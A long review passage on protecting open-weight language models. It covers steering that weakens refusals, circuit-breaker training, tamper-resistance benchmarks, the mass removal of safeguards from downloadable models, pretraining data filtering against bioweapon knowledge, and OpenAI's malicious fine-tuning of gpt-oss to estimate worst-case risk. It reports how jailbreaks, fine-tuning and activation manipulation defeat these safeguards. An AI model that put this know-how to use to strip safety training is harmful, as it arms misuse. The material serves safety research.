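| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The differences in the last two rows are based on few requests. With the JSON clamp, PAIR succeeded on seven requests instead of five, which could easily be chance. The CoP test is much larger, and the results without any jailbreak differ in the same direction.

Xiong and colleagues think the first few tokens of a reply explain much of the effect. A refusal usually starts with an apology, and a JSON reply starts with a bracket. Once the model has started in JSON, it tends to continue with an answer. They found steering changed the model's probabilities most in these first tokens. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* reports the same problem with vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

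A developer can try to protect refusals when making the vector, but this may not be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to stop models from refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They designed or adapted each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. With one common method, Llama 8B's safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 when the requests came with jailbreaks. Scores against jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 across all 20 combinations of method and model.

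Activation capping pushes a model toward the assistant's normal character, and it reduced harmful replies. It also acts on late layers, where random steering did less damage. But the tests measured harmful replies only for prompts that involve playing a character, so they wouldn't have shown whether capping made a model more vulnerable to another kind of jailbreak.

Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes the steering vector, its strength or the layers it acts on. The same advice applies to a company that downloads an open-weight model and steers it toward a certain tone or format. The model's own refusals may be the company's only safeguard, and the steering could weaken them without anyone noticing.

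## Circuit breakers trained into the weights

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still write the harmful answer if something bypasses the refusal. In 2024, researchers proposed circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The change is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it. But they can also change the weights, and later tests found that they can undo this kind of training with fairly little compute.

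### Two meanings of "circuit breaker"

"Circuit breaker" sometimes means a rule in the serving program that halts a reply, like the probe-gated interrupts Anthropic tested for Claude. It can also mean the training method that Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

A runtime rule makes the program stop running a model that could still continue its harmful answer. When the circuit breaker is trained into the weights, the program runs as usual, but the model's activations no longer lead to a useful answer. The text tends to turn into a refusal or nonsense, so when the researchers measured how often their models refused, they looked for garbled replies as well as the usual phrases of refusal.

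### How the training works

Zou and colleagues' method, which they call representation rerouting, uses two sets of examples. A representation here is the set of activations a text produces at a given layer.

To build the circuit breaker set, the researchers had a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. In models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, a harmful request might produce the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer, so the researchers deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the answers.

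The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, the researchers also added examples of correct refusals so that the training wouldn't damage the model's existing refusals.

During training, the program runs each example through the new model and a frozen copy of the original, and compares their activations. For harmful text, the loss is

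L_s = max(0, cos(h_orig, h_new))

Here h_orig is the original model's activation and h_new is the new model's. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If h_orig is (2, 1) and h_new is (1, 2), the cosine is 4/5, so the loss is 0.8. Training can bring it to 0 by moving h_new to (−1, 2), which is at right angles to the original. Because of the maximum in the formula, moving h_new further, for example to (−2, −1), doesn't lower the loss any more.

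For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = |h_orig − h_new|

If the original activation is (2, 1) and the new one is (2.3, 1.4), the loss is 0.5. Training is meant to keep this loss small so that the later layers receive nearly the same input as before.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change over the T steps of training:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

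At the start, nearly all the weight is on disrupting harmful text. By the last step, the two parts of the loss have equal weight. The researchers used α = 10 for Llama 3 and trained for 150 steps. With losses of 0.8 on harmful text and 0.5 on ordinary text, as in the examples, ordinary text contributes 3% of the total loss at step 15 and 38% at step 150.

Earlier methods pushed harmful activations toward a random vector. Zou and colleagues tried several versions of this, some of which failed to train, and found that pushing the activations to a right angle from their original direction was more stable. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and adjusted the weights with LoRA, which trains small matrices that a developer can add to the model's existing weights. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

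To check the effect of circuit breaking, the researchers gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations before and after training. The activations diverged quickly from layer 10 on, before the model had generated any tokens. Circuit breaking can disrupt a harmful answer at any point, which is an advantage over refusal training, which mostly works at the start of a reply.

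### What the first tests found

The researchers measured how often two small open-weight models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, both with the plain requests and under nine kinds of attack. On average, Llama 3 8B complied 38.1% of the time before the training and 3.8% after it. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores for general ability barely changed. The method also worked on a model that reads images and on one that calls outside software, where harmful actions under attack fell from 82% to 14%.

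The training made the models refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3's refusal rate on 500 ordinary prompts rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Both new rates are well below the 20.6% the researchers measured for Claude 3 Opus, but Llama's nearly tripled, which a company with many customers would notice. Protection was weaker against kinds of harm that the training examples didn't cover well.

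Zou and colleagues also compared their retrained models with the other kind of "circuit breaker", a probe-triggered stop. They trained probes on the same examples and had the program replace the reply with a refusal if any token scored too high. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as the retrained models did. The figures are rates of harmful compliance, averaged over the plain requests and four kinds of attack.

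| Safeguard | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe that halts the reply | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as the probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Representation rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Rerouting did best on average, though the better probe came close on Mistral. The attackers in this test didn't know about the probes or try to fool them, so the probes might do worse in practice. The researchers also suggest combining the two methods by using a probe to detect when the trained circuit breaker has activated, so that the program can end the reply with a clear message instead of showing the user nonsense.

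Some of the attacks assumed full access to the running model, including one that steered its activations away from refusal. Under this steering, Llama 3's compliance rate was 91.2% without circuit breakers and 8.7% with them. But none of the attacks changed the weights. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original paper had overstated the method's robustness even to attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

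### Why the safeguard travels but may not last

Circuit breaking changes the model's weights, which every program that runs the model reads anyway. Unlike a clamp, it needs no extra operation in the program, so deleting a line of code won't remove it.

However, anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and circuit-breaker training doesn't account for that. Its losses depend on what the model does now, not on how easily more training could change it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in terms of gradients, which determine how far each weight moves in a training step.

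Two models can behave identically at release but differ in how quickly further training restores their harmful output. In a toy model with two weights, a and b, the harmful output is a × b, and safety training has brought it to 0 by setting a to 0. Someone then trains the model toward an output of 1, with the usual squared-error loss and a step size of 0.05. The first step changes a by 0.05 × b. If b is 4, a becomes 0.2 and the output rises to 0.8. If b is 0.1, a becomes 0.005 and the output is only 0.0005.

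Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3.5-2B. They applied several methods meant to suppress a topic, then trained the models on new facts about it. Extraction strength, which measures how much of a target text the model can reproduce, rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU, the earlier technique that Zou and colleagues built on, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another method. The model had never learned these facts, so the experiment tests whether suppression prevents new learning, which is slightly different from whether it prevents recovery of suppressed knowledge.

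The researchers propose training that also shrinks the gradients, and report that it resists later fine-tuning better than the older methods. But it may be hard to find all the routes through which a model can learn. When they blocked learning through the most sensitive 10% of channels in each layer, the model still made about three quarters of its usual gain.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a trained-in safeguard. Researchers measure it in examples, computing time, money or training steps, where a step is one update of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. They also have to measure the result, such as how many harmful requests the model now answers or how much dangerous knowledge it has recovered.

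A model that agrees to everything isn't dangerous if the tampering has ruined its abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general knowledge test, fell from 59% to 18% when they chose the tampering only by how harmful it made the replies. They therefore counted only tampering that lowered this score by a tenth or less.

Their measure of harm is StrongREJECT, in which a language model grades each reply:

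score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate, from 1 to 5, how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and a fully detailed, convincing answer scores 1. After malicious tampering, ordinary Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests, with average ratings of 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting those averages into the formula gives about 0.85, which matches the published average score.

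The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of measure. A safeguard may resist thousands of training steps under one attack setting and fail quickly under another, so a developer who tests only the first will overestimate how well it works. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for nearly every attack on each model and reported the worst result. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

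Several hundred steps take little time. The original circuit-breaker training took 20 minutes for 150 steps on one GPU, so 600 steps would take 80 minutes at that speed. Larger models and longer texts would take more time, but would still need only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a model from scratch.

### How circuit breakers held up

*TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models, including a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B released by the method's inventors. Hossain and colleagues managed to tamper with all 21. Each model's worst score was above 0.74, and its general ability remained largely intact.

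After malicious tampering, the model with circuit breakers refused roughly one request in ten, about as often as ordinary Llama 3. A working circuit breaker might produce nonsense instead of a refusal, so the refusal rate alone could be misleading. But nonsense would get a low StrongREJECT score, and this model's worst score, like every other model's, was above 0.74. At least one kind of tampering therefore produced detailed harmful answers.

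Contrastive representation learning, a later extension of circuit breaking, did no better against malicious tampering. Its average score was 0.85, the same as for ordinary Llama 3. It helped somewhat when people fine-tuned the model on harmless text, which can accidentally weaken refusals. The average was then 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence.

Most of these tests used models with at most 8 billion weights. In a smaller set of tests, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be harder to tamper with.

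### Training against simulated attacks

Since circuit breaking doesn't account for further training, a natural improvement is to simulate that training in advance. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, does this. At each step, the program makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a short time, and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful:

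L = average harm after a simulated attack + λ · damage to ordinary behaviour

The constant λ sets how much the ordinary behaviour counts. TAR can only simulate a sample of possible attacks, and a real attacker may train longer or differently.

Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR model resisted tampering somewhat. It still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama 3, and its worst score was 0.12 lower. But it was much less capable than ordinary Llama 3 even before anyone tampered with it. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%, it scored 18%, compared with about 45% for ordinary Llama 3. It lost some points by ignoring the required answer format, but more lenient grading raised its score only to 24%. Few companies would want to release a model that had lost so much ability.

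The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, including their own version of TAR. Their TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. Four of the defences changed the score by no more than 0.04 on the two models that had already had ordinary safety training. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' abilities but still left them with average scores of at least 0.70.

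SEAM is instead meant to make training on harmful data damage the model's ordinary abilities. It trains the model until the gradient for harmful data points the opposite way from the gradient for ordinary data. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), a training step on harmful data with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary loss by the same amount. An attacker who continues would end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer them competently.

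### Tampering without training

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University tested two well-known attack methods that involve no training. For each of three sets of harmful requests, the table gives the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after the stronger attack.

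| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more when nobody attacked it, but gave little protection against this attack. This is as expected, because SEAM's defence responds to harmful training and the attack involved none. TAR did better, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It gives 62% for AdvBench and 33% for HarmBench in one place, but 68% and 77% elsewhere.

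The scoring behind these rates also favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the attack and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But ten versions chosen in advance using other requests were nearly as effective, with rates of 70%, 96% and 93% for SEAM. Adding this kind of attack to the defensive training reduced its success by 10% to 20%. The researchers conclude that a safeguard that suppresses harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge remains vulnerable.

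*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, supports this with other models. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that its developers had made safer during pretraining, and Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard. Manipulating either the prompts or the internal activations substantially increased harmful replies. The researchers want developers to test for manipulation of prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

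Manipulating activations, like steering or clamping, is an intervention made while the model is running. People who hold the weights can therefore leave out the developer's interventions and add their own to weaken the safeguards trained into the weights. Those safeguards have to withstand both these added interventions and further training.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is similarly cautious. It calls the safeguards on open-weight models "relatively easy to remove" and says careful filtering of the training data is the hardest to strip out. It lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge as a research priority, but warns that prevention alone won't be enough once the weights are public.

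### Altered models in circulation

People already remove safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that one removal tool had produced more than 3,500 altered models, which people had downloaded 13 million times, according to the tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Weidmann claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

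Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to the safety tests it runs before a release. Meta declined to comment.

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with the same general technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. These probably overlap with the more than 8,000 that CBS News found, and one original model can appear in many altered versions.

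The number of downloads also doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they do with them. One person may download several versions, and a company may download the same one repeatedly. WXXI News describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. These models run on people's own computers, so nobody can monitor their use.

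The figures mostly seem to involve models with ordinary refusal training. They show that many people want models without safeguards and can easily get them, but they don't measure how well circuit breakers or TAR would have resisted removal.

### Whether a higher cost still helps

Defenders of tamper-resistant training can argue that a safeguard is useful if removing it takes enough skill, time or money that some people give up. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this using a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster to resist this attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, where lower is better. On Llama 3 8B before safety training, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned this way still scored at least 0.82.

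A defence like this could help against accidents or half-hearted attempts. The growth in altered models also suggests that more people remove safeguards when it takes less effort. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but is now much easier for the average person. The number of altered models on Hugging Face grew tenfold over roughly the same period, although open-weight models also became better and more popular.

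Only one person has to remove the safeguard. They can upload the altered model, and everyone else can download it as easily as the original. Altered models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, according to Weidmann's figures. If a better safeguard raised the cost of removal to $10,000, that would be less than $3 per download. That cost would deter someone who has to do the work alone, for example because nobody has shared an altered version of the model they want.

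The protection therefore depends partly on the websites that host models. If these sites restricted altered copies, more people would have to remove the safeguards themselves, which would make tamper resistance more useful. But copies can spread through other channels, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if the main platforms take altered models down.

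## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training and circuit breakers are applied to a model that may already have learned something dangerous. A developer can instead remove dangerous texts from the data before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, and found that their filtered models withstood far more retraining than models with circuit breakers. In October 2026, another group argued that such results may depend on an arbitrary feature of the weights rather than on what the models know.

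### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the answer stored in its weights. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 dangerous facts and safety training has taught it to refuse questions about them. Fine-tuning it to answer 20 of those questions may undo the refusal in general, so that it answers the other 980 too. If the model had never learned the facts, the same fine-tuning would teach it those 20 and perhaps a little about the rest.

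Researchers can test for suppressed knowledge by training a model on some of the dangerous material and asking about the rest. They can also train it on unrelated text, which can weaken the model's refusals but can't supply missing facts.

A model trained on filtered data can still have some of the dangerous knowledge. The filter misses some texts, and a model that has read a lot of ordinary biology can work out part of what the filter removed.

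### How the filter worked

The researchers used 24,453 biomedical papers from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as examples of what to remove. The benchmark also includes a public test of knowledge close to bioweapons research. Its papers and questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

The filter's first stage used a list of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 15,231 of the papers and checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology. Any document with two or more of the remaining terms failed this stage. Searching for words takes very little compute, which matters with 410 million documents to check. About 35 million of them, or 8.42%, failed.

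In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which ModernBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the flagged documents. The filter removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, a very low threshold that favoured removing too much over too little.

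Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and practice questions. The "strong" filter used the word list alone in both phases and removed 9.36% of the documents in the second phase. The "weak" filter used the word list in the first phase and both stages in the second, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

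Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter used less than 1% as much computation as training one model. All the training runs together cost $476,000.

### What the filtered models knew

The models have 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half the WMDP biology questions right, so the models contain less knowledge than others of their size. The models also had no chat training, so trained refusals could not affect the results.

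For comparison, the researchers added circuit breakers to the unfiltered model. In another version, they also used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training so that the safeguard can withstand such disturbances.

The WMDP biology test has 1,273 questions with four choices each. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the questions from the choices alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those and kept 868. In a harder version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the other choices, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

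| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, choices shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

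The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately, but they still beat guessing when the prompt listed all the choices. Circuit breakers worked slightly better than filtering on that second version of the test. Filtering changed general abilities little, though the model trained with the strong filter scored almost two points lower on MMLU. The weak filter's gain on LAMBADA may be chance variation between training runs.

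The unfiltered model was only 18 points above guessing on the multiple-choice version, so it hadn't learned much of this material. Llama 3.1 8B gets 64.6% on the same questions. A developer filtering the data for a more capable model would have to prevent a lot more learning to get down to the same score.

### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the knowledge left out of their training by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

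The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. The articles were not a source of the missing biology, so this is good evidence that the circuit breakers had suppressed knowledge that the filtered models lacked. The result also matters to companies that fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents, because doing so could disable its circuit breakers.

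But 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what each model read in training. A run took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $136 to rent at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

Deep Ignorance argues that an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. But that sum also paid for test questions, which an attacker may not need. One person could also do the work and share the result, as happens with altered models today.

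### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. To test how well, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they had kept the general biology knowledge and reading ability needed to find the answer in it.

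This limit may matter less than it seems, since a person who has found the right paper can also read it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools. But a model could still help by explaining a paper its user doesn't understand, and the open-book test doesn't measure how much such explanations help.

Circuit breakers did much better here, because they can disrupt an answer whether its facts come from the weights or the prompt. The researchers therefore combined them with filtering. Models with both safeguards resisted open-book questions, prompts containing 16 worked examples, and direct manipulation of their activations. But they were at best slightly harder to fine-tune than models with filtering alone.

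Fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every combination of defenses. A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaker and the prompt supplied the facts that the filter had kept out of the training data.

The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to teach the model the correct facts later than if it simply lacked them. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the model's scores on the dangerous questions.

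### The October 2026 challenge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model's ignorance can't by itself guarantee that it will be slow to learn. They measure ignorance with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the mutual information is zero, nothing about the harmful data or the right answers can be learned from the model.

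The simplest example is a model with one weight, a, whose prediction is a × x. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always x. If a is 0, the model predicts 0 every time and has no information about the answer, even though its input contains everything it needs. With the usual squared-error loss and a step size of 1, a single training step changes a to 1, and the model is then always right.

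The same model can also have different weights. Suppose part of a model depends only on the product of two weights. The pairs (2, 3) and (12, 0.5) both give 6, so the model behaves identically with either. Now suppose training pushes the product upward with a step size of 0.01. Each weight changes by 0.01 times the other:

2.03 × 3.02 ≈ 6.13

12.005 × 0.62 ≈ 7.44

The second pair's product rises eleven times as much in one step, so switching from the second pair to the first would slow learning by the same factor. The attention steps in a language model contain products like this, and whoever holds the weights can rescale them without any training or data. A guarantee of slow learning therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can produce.

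Rosati and colleagues tested this on the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, then tested it on 100 others. The table gives the final accuracy averaged over three runs and the median number of updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions | Other questions | Updates to 60% |
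|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling its weights made the unfiltered model slower to train than the original filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all its knowledge. So a developer could make a model look tamper-resistant in a short test without removing any knowledge. The rescaling wouldn't protect the model, because an attacker could scale the weights back.

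Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier resistance results "are simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because they rescaled the filtered model to learn faster but compared it with an unfiltered model they hadn't rescaled. By their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest-learning version of each, and the unfiltered model might also learn faster with different scaling.

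The filtered model also caught up only on the questions it had trained on. On the other questions, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6. That remaining gap is uncertain because each score is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about five points. Some of the filtered model's improvement may also have come from learning the test's shortcuts rather than biology, since the test used all 1,273 questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded as guessable.

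The original attack was quite different, training the model on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. Nobody appears to have repeated it with a rescaled model, so it is unclear whether rescaling would let an attacker restore the missing biology knowledge much sooner, or whether filtering would keep its large lead over circuit breakers.

The challenge undermines the use of a step count as a guarantee and the assumption that slow learning must come from missing knowledge. It doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models know less when released, with little loss of general ability. It also doesn't affect the Wikipedia result or the open-book limit. Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they say that filtering can still be useful and may slow an attack.

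O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In August 2026, before the challenge, Casper, O'Brien and others described careful selection of training data as a key way to make models safer, including against tampering.

### A less favourable measure

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also found that filtering can be easy to undo, at least by one measure. They trained models with up to about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After filtering out the most medical fifth of the training data, they counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000.

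This is consistent with the 305-million-token result in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer a question about a particular virus. The models and subject matter also differed.

In these tests, the filter didn't last longer in larger models. The smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed about 130,000 tokens to catch up. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says earlier research by Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. A larger model may start further behind and still catch up quickly.

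Glarou and Jaggi's remedy is to suppress the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they add one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying an older suppression method after pretraining raised the number only to 150,000. Suppression can therefore add a lot to filtering if it starts early enough, although 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text. Rosati and colleagues' objection applies here too, since rescaling the weights might change these counts.

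### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small share of texts. Much of the knowledge in the WMDP biology test fits this description. A model can be useful for writing, programming and school biology without training on detailed papers about how viruses spread. Developers of specialized biology models also filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins.

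In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill overlaps with ordinary programming. An attacker has to understand operating systems, networks and common coding mistakes, and so does a programmer who wants to fix those mistakes. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail) in its search terms for offensive security, but developers also use fuzzing to find bugs in their own software. Filtering out only hacking guides would leave most of the underlying skill in place, and the model would become much worse at programming if the filter also removed everything else an attacker might need.

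*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) illustrates how close hazardous and harmless knowledge can be. Its method marks hazardous documents during further training instead of deleting them. For biology, the researchers needed only general text to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, they marked 849 documents and had to add 4,173 others from the same field, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless security questions.

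Filtering also seems to do little to change general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune for harmful replies, and it was easier to manipulate with prompts that contained worked examples. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for behaviour that a model can learn from many kinds of text.

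Hacking is more of a skill than a tendency, but a model can also learn much of it from ordinary text and code. A model that programs well could probably use a hacking guide supplied in its prompt, just as the filtered models used the biology abstracts. Training data may also be easier to get than in biology, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked, while checking a claim about a virus may take a laboratory.

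## gpt-oss: judging a release as if its safeguards were gone

Before publishing a model, a developer can remove its safeguards and measure how dangerous the model becomes, rather than predict how well the safeguards will resist tampering. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to publish the original weights. It did not release the altered versions.

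### Why a refusal test isn't enough

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT agent, one of its closed models, as High, but it could put protections around that model because it ran the servers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) points out that once the weights are released, OpenAI can't add safeguards or revoke anyone's access.

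Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that attackers don't have to use the model as published. The released gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' score of about 20%.

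The OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate for unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They left out self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

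### What the fine-tuning achieved

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
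| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Multiple choice on unwritten lab knowledge | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The altered model did well on written questions but was worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training data for that skill. Its one-point lead over o3 on unwritten knowledge is uncertain. The model card gives results for the final release version instead of a slightly earlier one, and in those results o3 scored higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. The two models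 probably performed about equally on this test.

OpenAI ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual questioning, placed it below o3 in reliability and depth.

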